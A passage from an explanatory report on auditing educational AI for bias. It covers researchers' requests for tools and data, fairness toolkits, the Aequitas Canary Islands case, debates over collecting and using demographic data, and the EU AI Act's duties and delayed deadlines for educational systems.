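Zhao and colleagues used a simulated student partly because exposing real students to biased tutoring would be unethical. A school could avoid most of that problem by randomly assigning students to one of two kinds of feedback that it would be willing to send, one written with the student's description and one without. It could then compare the next essay that each student writes unaided. If English learners improved more when the model was given their designation, that would justify adapting the feedback to it. If fluent Hispanic students improved less when the model was given their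 ethnicity, the change in feedback would have reduced their learning. The trial would have to be large, because showing that an effect differs between two groups of equal size takes about four times as many students as showing an average effect as large as that difference.

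## The metrics, data and tools that researchers have asked for

Most of the audits described so far were research projects in which a team wrote its own code and used whatever student records it could get. In *Experts’ View on Challenges and Needs for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*, Fenu, Galici and Marras (2022) surveyed what researchers would need to make such checks routine, and concluded that education-specific resources, metrics, processes and tools were "urgently needed". Since then, there has been more progress on software than on data.

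### Who answered, and what they asked for

In late 2021, Fenu and colleagues emailed 2,175 people who had published that year at leading conferences on educational technology or in journal issues about fairness. Of these, 136 (6%) completed at least one section of the main questions. In January 2022 the team interviewed 28 of these respondents (29 by another count in the paper) for half an hour each.

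People who already care about fairness were probably more likely to answer the survey. The paper also reports what "most" or "several" respondents thought without giving counts, so it is better evidence of which problems developers face than of how common each opinion is. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the respondents mostly had predictive models in mind.

| Request | What respondents described |
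|---|---|
| Local data | Bias in education has local causes, so a bigger data set may not reveal them |
| Checks at every stage | Fairness reviews from the choice of data through to the system in use |
| Open data and code | Published models that outsiders can inspect, although copyright gets in the way |
| Independent and participatory audits | A third party that sends test cases to a system, or a learner advocate who studies its later effects |
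| Shared frameworks | Universities and companies in several countries collecting data and testing models in the same way |
| Named responsibility | A guarantor who pays a penalty if the system breaks a fairness promise, as cloud providers do for failures |
| Long-term evaluation | Evidence that students do well in class later, beyond whether a hint helped with one question |

Most respondents also doubted that fairness metrics from the wider AI field suit education. One complained that developers optimise a metric and then call an unfair outcome fair because the number looks good.

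Respondents disagreed about whether to tell students that a system works less well for some groups. One worried about stereotype threat, in which reminding people of a negative stereotype about their group can lower their performance. Others thought students had a right to know about a system's shortcomings, so that it would not steer them into a decision it could not advise on well. A college could address much of both concerns by publishing each group's error rates where anyone can find them and keeping group comparisons off the screen that shows a student's own prediction.

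### Software for checking a model

Software for calculating fairness metrics now exists. *Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness with the MADD Metric* came with maddlib, a free Python package that calculates MADD and uses it to correct a model's scores. Packages in R and Python calculate ABROCA, and RSMTool covers automated scoring. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) are general toolkits that calculate gaps in demographic parity and equalised odds and include methods for narrowing them. All of these tools need little more than a table of predictions and group labels, plus actual outcomes for the metrics that use them.

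In their review for the OECD, Baker and colleagues explain that general toolkits treat every row of data as interchangeable, so they don't account for the layers in school data, where answers are grouped by student, students by class, and classes by school. Students in the same school share teachers and are marked in similar ways, so a model's errors for them tend to be alike.

Suppose an auditor compares a model's errors for rural and urban pupils, with 1,000 rural pupils in 40 schools, 25 from each. If the correlation between errors within a school is 0.2, the variance of the rural average is larger than a toolkit would assume by a factor of

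$$1 + (25-1)\times 0.2 = 5.8$$

The 1,000 pupils then provide about as much information as 172 independent pupils, so the correct confidence interval is about 2.4 times as wide as the toolkit's. Many gaps that the toolkit marks as significant could be due to chance.

The way pupils are grouped into schools can also mislead an auditor about the cause of a gap. If most of a district's Somali pupils attend one school, and that school records absences differently, the model may look biased against Somali pupils when it is wrong about everyone at the school. The remedy is to fix the school's records, because adjusting the model for Somali pupils across the district would not help their classmates. A toolkit that ignores schools cannot distinguish a school-wide error from bias against Somali pupils.

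Baker and Hawn called for standard packages in Python and R that would extend the general toolkits to education. They limited the request to metrics because nobody yet knew which methods of correcting a model work best on student data. The Ontario study supports their caution, since published corrections often made matters worse for struggling students. The OECD review still listed the lack of education-specific toolkits as an obstacle. maddlib meets only part of the need because it computes one metric for two groups at a time.

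### Open data sets

Baker and Hawn also asked for reference data sets that researchers could use to compare metrics and corrections. They wanted these to include many demographic variables, several kinds of outcome, and clear evidence of bias for the methods to detect.

The Open University data set, published in 2017, is the closest substitute in wide use. It covers 32,593 students in 22 runs of online courses from 2013 and 2014, and includes gender, age band, disability, region, previous education and the deprivation level of the student's home area. It has no information on ethnicity or first language. The students were mostly adults studying at a distance with one British university, and they wrote their assignments years before chatbots could have helped. A model that works fairly on these records may not work fairly for 14-year-olds at school in 2026.

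Researchers keep choosing the data set partly because others have used it, which makes results comparable. The MADD papers, Kim and Kim's work on counterfactual fairness, and the audit of knowledge tracing networks by Dang and colleagues all used it. When those studies agree, it may be partly because they used data on the same students.

Open data also does little to meet the request for local data. A consortium could meet both requests by sharing definitions instead of records. Each college would apply the same definitions to its own data to calculate the shares of students missed and wrongly flagged, then publish the counts. The colleges could pool the counts for small groups and still see their own results.

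FairAIED, a survey by Chinta and colleagues, sorts biases by whether they come from the data, the algorithm or the way people interact with the system, and reviews metrics and corrections. Developers can use these categories to decide where to check for bias at each stage. The survey also covers cases that a list of metrics would miss, such as a medical school whose AI designed its curriculum largely from Western journals, so students from other regions were taught less about the diseases they would treat at home. Each school still has to decide how large a gap between groups it should accept.

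### A test in the Canary Islands

Aequitas, a European project on fair AI, tried a more local approach. In one of its cases, a model would use third-grade records to predict which pupils in the Canary Islands will later struggle or excel, so that schools can offer extra teaching or enrichment. The regional evaluation agency supplied 83,857 records with 554 variables each, collected between 2015 and 2019. The records combine test scores in three subjects with questionnaires for pupils, families, teachers and head teachers.

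The project began with workshops where technical, legal, ethical and policy experts discussed whether anyone should use AI for this at all. They said the system would be acceptable if it was transparent and free of bias, and gave parents and pupils feedback and a way to seek redress. They expected parents and teachers to worry about bias. Including parents and pupils in the workshops would have been closer to the participatory audits that Fenu's respondents wanted.

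Tracing how information reaches decision-makers revealed a serious gap in the data. Schools on the islands apparently already give some pupils extra help, but the records do not show who received it. A model trained on these records cannot distinguish a pupil who recovered unaided from one who recovered because of a tutor. Family questionnaires were also missing for between 20% and 40% of pupils in each year group, and these pupils may well come from more disadvantaged families.

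Aequitas measured fairness partly with conditional demographic disparity, which compares groups only among pupils who share some other trait, such as study time. Suppose that in each of two groups, a model predicts low marks for half of the pupils who study little and a tenth of those who study a lot. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second study little, the model predicts low marks for 34% of the first group and 18% of the second, but the gap disappears among pupils with the same study time.

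In the project's tests, more models counted as fair once the researchers took study time into account. Whether those models are fair depends on why study time differs. If pupils in the first group study less because they look after younger siblings, the conditional measure treats a disadvantage as a legitimate reason for the gap between groups.

Socio-economic residualisation worked best of the corrections tested. It predicts each pupil's score from circumstances such as parents' education and immigration background, subtracts that prediction, and trains the model on what is left, which the researchers interpret as effort. Aequitas found that this narrowed gaps without an unacceptable loss of accuracy.

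The method suits some decisions better than others. Scores on the islands' tests average 500, and the agency classes anything below 400 as low. Suppose a pupil from a poor family scores 390 when their circumstances predict 380, and a pupil from a wealthy family scores 500 when theirs predict 560. Subtracting the predicted scores leaves the first pupil at +10 and the second at −60, so the second looks like the greater concern. That ranking makes sense for enrichment places, which a school may want to use to reward pupils who have done better than their circumstances predict. For remedial teaching, it puts the wealthy pupil ahead of the poor pupil, who needs more help.

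The project also ran stress tests on artificial data with exaggerated imbalances. The correction weakened once a group made up less than about 5% of pupils, and Aequitas concluded that no algorithm can replace representative data.

### Which groups researchers have studied

The OECD review counted the studies of algorithmic bias in education that had examined each characteristic.

| Characteristic | Studies | Where |
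|---|---|---|
| Gender | 17 | 12 in the US, 2 in Europe, 3 in Chile and Australia |
| Race or ethnicity | 16 | US |
| Family income or type of school | 6 | 5 in the US, 1 in Chile |
| Parents' education | 5 | 4 in the US, 1 in Europe |
| Native language | 4 | 2 in the US, 1 in Europe, 1 in Australia |
| Disability | 2 | 1 in the US, 1 in Europe |
| Urban or rural home | 2 | US |
| Family member in the military | 1 | US |

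The algorithms studied typically worked less well for Black and Hispanic students, but some worked better for female students and others for male students. Several later US studies of race found smaller gaps than the earlier ones. Researchers may previously have left small gaps unpublished, or they may now be studying a wider range of systems.

Baker and Hawn note that Indigenous students rarely appear in the research, and that researchers often treat large groups as uniform, placing Japanese-American and Cambodian-American students in one category. To decide which groups deserve an audit, they ask whether a student, teacher or designer could change the characteristic. On this test, a model that works badly for students who deliberately trick the software is not biased against them, because they could stop. Where a student grew up would be grounds for an audit, because the student cannot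 choose it.

The OECD review found no studies of religion, age, sexual orientation, transgender students, the children of migrant workers, or specific disabilities other than speech impairments. Researchers have begun to study some of these. Dang and colleagues tested for age gaps at the Open University, and Weissburg and colleagues included religion and neurodivergence in their prompts for language models. The research is still limited, since neither study measured how much these students learned.

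### Whether to record students' groups

An auditor can compare groups only if someone has recorded who belongs to them, and often nobody has. The OECD review says research rules discourage collecting this data. In the US, a researcher may need parents' consent for a study that collects demographic data but no consent for one that doesn't, so it is easier to ignore bias. Companies also have a reason not to look for bias, since published evidence of it invites criticism, lawsuits and attacks from competitors. Some privacy laws would also make companies delete records before anyone could learn whether the students graduated.

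Ryan Baker, a co-author of both reviews, is the most persistent advocate of collecting the data. Baker and Hawn recommend recording gender, race, ethnicity and national origin whenever possible, and other characteristics such as disability and parents' education where researchers can. The OECD review adds that governments should require collection under strict safeguards and give partial liability protection to companies that follow them.

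An example from language testing supports this argument. Researchers found that automated essay scores on the TOEFL were lower than human scores for speakers of Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, relative to other test-takers. They could detect this only because they had records of test-takers' native languages. The test's developer then changed its procedure. One person and the machine now score each essay, a second person reads it if their scores differ substantially, and the machine's score is discarded if the two people agree.

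Objections to collecting student data concern what schools and vendors do with it. The MIT Press Reader's *Privacy and Paternalism* cites a 2016 study of 118 software services used in schools, of which 78 kept data after students had graduated and only 48 encrypted personal information. These figures are ten years old, but an expert told Education Week (2023) that student data laws are rarely enforced. The same article quotes the founder of a Minnesota community group who feared that sensitive records would reach people with no right to see them. Anonymising records does not fully protect students, because a class may have only one Indigenous girl, who could still be identified. Student Privacy Compass' *Balancing equity and privacy in education* accepts that schools need group data to find inequality, but argues that students should not have to fear that a recorded learning disability will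 limit their opportunities.

Withholding demographic data from a vendor does not stop its model from treating groups differently. Chinta and colleagues cite research in which a classifier could identify an applicant's gender and household income from the application essay alone, so a model's output can depend on a student's background even when the auditor has no record of it.

Some of the conflict disappears if the vendor never holds the group data. A school already has much of it for other purposes. The vendor could send the school its predictions, and the school could match them to its own records, calculate the error rates for each group and publish only the totals. Baker and Hawn mention a similar arrangement in which researchers run analyses on variables they cannot view. Having the school do the calculation would not help where it has never recorded a characteristic, or where a group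 is so small that the totals identify its members.

### Whether a model should use the group to predict

Recording students' race to audit a model does not require using race as an input. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, recommend keeping demographic data for audits. About half of the educational data mining papers that use demographic data include it as a model input. Among commercial early warning systems in US schools, PowerSchool's used demographic inputs, while those from BrightBytes and Infinite Campus did not.

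The main argument for demographic inputs is accuracy. If racism makes one of two students with identical records more likely to drop out, a model that uses race as an input should predict better. Some studies found clear gains, but others found no difference, and one found that grade predictions got worse. Gains may be more likely when the model has little other information about a student.

*Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* found no significant gain from including attributes such as race, but argued for including them because leaving them out could amount to "colour-blind" racism, which ignores structural inequality and so preserves it. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues respond that including race can also preserve that inequality. A teacher who learns that a student is at risk partly because of race may blame the student's culture and conclude that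 the school can do nothing.

Their strongest objection is that demographic inputs can make a prediction less useful to staff. A school can act on a student's absences but not on the student's ethnicity. When the two are correlated, a model that uses both may put the weight on ethnicity, which hides the effect of absences. In some systems, a single demographic variable has accounted for more than a quarter of a model's predictive power. Ethnicity also stays the same however much help the student gets, so the part of the predicted risk that is based on it can never fall.

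A model given demographic inputs can also reproduce prejudice in the labels it was trained on. In one study, students of a disadvantaged racial group received lower course grades than other students with the same assignment marks and participation. Adding race made the model more accurate because it learned to predict those lower grades. If instructors were marking that group down, warning them that the students were at risk would not address the biased grading.

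However, when flagged students get help, a model that leaves out ethnicity can give one group too little support. If students in that group run out of money more often and the college's records do not show this, the model will underestimate their risk. Until the college records why students leave, it has to weigh the harm of missing these students against the harm of a risk score that depends on ethnicity.

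### Outside audits and legal duties

Outsiders can test some systems without the vendor's cooperation, as Common Sense Media did when it changed the names in its requests to AI teacher assistants. Early warning systems are harder to test because outsiders cannot log in and the contract may forbid even the college to inspect the model. Baker and Hawn suggest a compromise borrowed from medicine, in which companies would let designated scientists review their algorithms for bias without making the algorithms public. The nonprofit Digital Promise runs a voluntary program that certifies products designed with attention to racial equity.

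The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes part of the way towards naming who is responsible by dividing duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, such as the schools that use it. The heaviest duties apply to uses that the Act lists as high-risk. In education these include deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, judging what level of education a student should receive, and monitoring students for cheating in tests. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) devote separate sections to admissions and to learning outcomes.

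Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system used in education is high-risk. Software that marks a final exam clearly evaluates learning outcomes, which is on the list of high-risk uses. The list does not name dropout prediction, so whether an early warning system is high-risk will depend on what its provider intends it for.

The high-risk duties should have started on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them, after delays in writing the technical standards that providers would use to show that they comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

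- Systems on the high-risk list, including those for education, must comply from 2 December 2027.
- Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless the provider substantially modifies them.
- Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which should eventually bring in the older software in many state schools.

A company that sells exam-marking software to private schools could therefore avoid the duties by launching before December 2027 and changing little afterwards.

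Once the duties apply, providers of high-risk systems must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and work to prevent and correct them. The Act does not name a fairness metric or set a maximum gap between groups.

The 2026 regulation also changes the rules on using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could rely on the AI Act to do this. Deployers now can too, as can providers of other AI systems, but only where it is strictly necessary. They must first consider whether non-sensitive or synthetic data would be enough, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it on time. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies pressed for narrow limits of this kind in January 2026.

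Orrick notes that the wider permission creates no duty to test for bias. The law follows the OECD review's advice not to let privacy rules block audits, but it does not adopt the review's proposal to require published results of bias checks for every educational algorithm above a certain scale, perhaps 1,000 active users.

In the United States, the protections that Baker and Hawn describe come from general anti-discrimination law, developed through statutes and rulings since the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It forbids discrimination but does not specify which groups a vendor should test or how. Baker and Hawn cite a legal argument that treating groups differently in an early warning system could be justified if the system's benefits outweigh its harms, students know about it and can opt out, and the help it triggers is closely matched to the need.

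School districts also have some power as customers. Baker and Hawn report that some districts have begun asking vendors for evidence that a product works for students like their own. A district could also write into the contract a right to run test cases, a limit on the gap between groups in the share of students missed, and a penalty for exceeding that limit. These terms would give the district the kind of guarantee that one of Fenu's respondents compared to a cloud provider's, without waiting for legislation.
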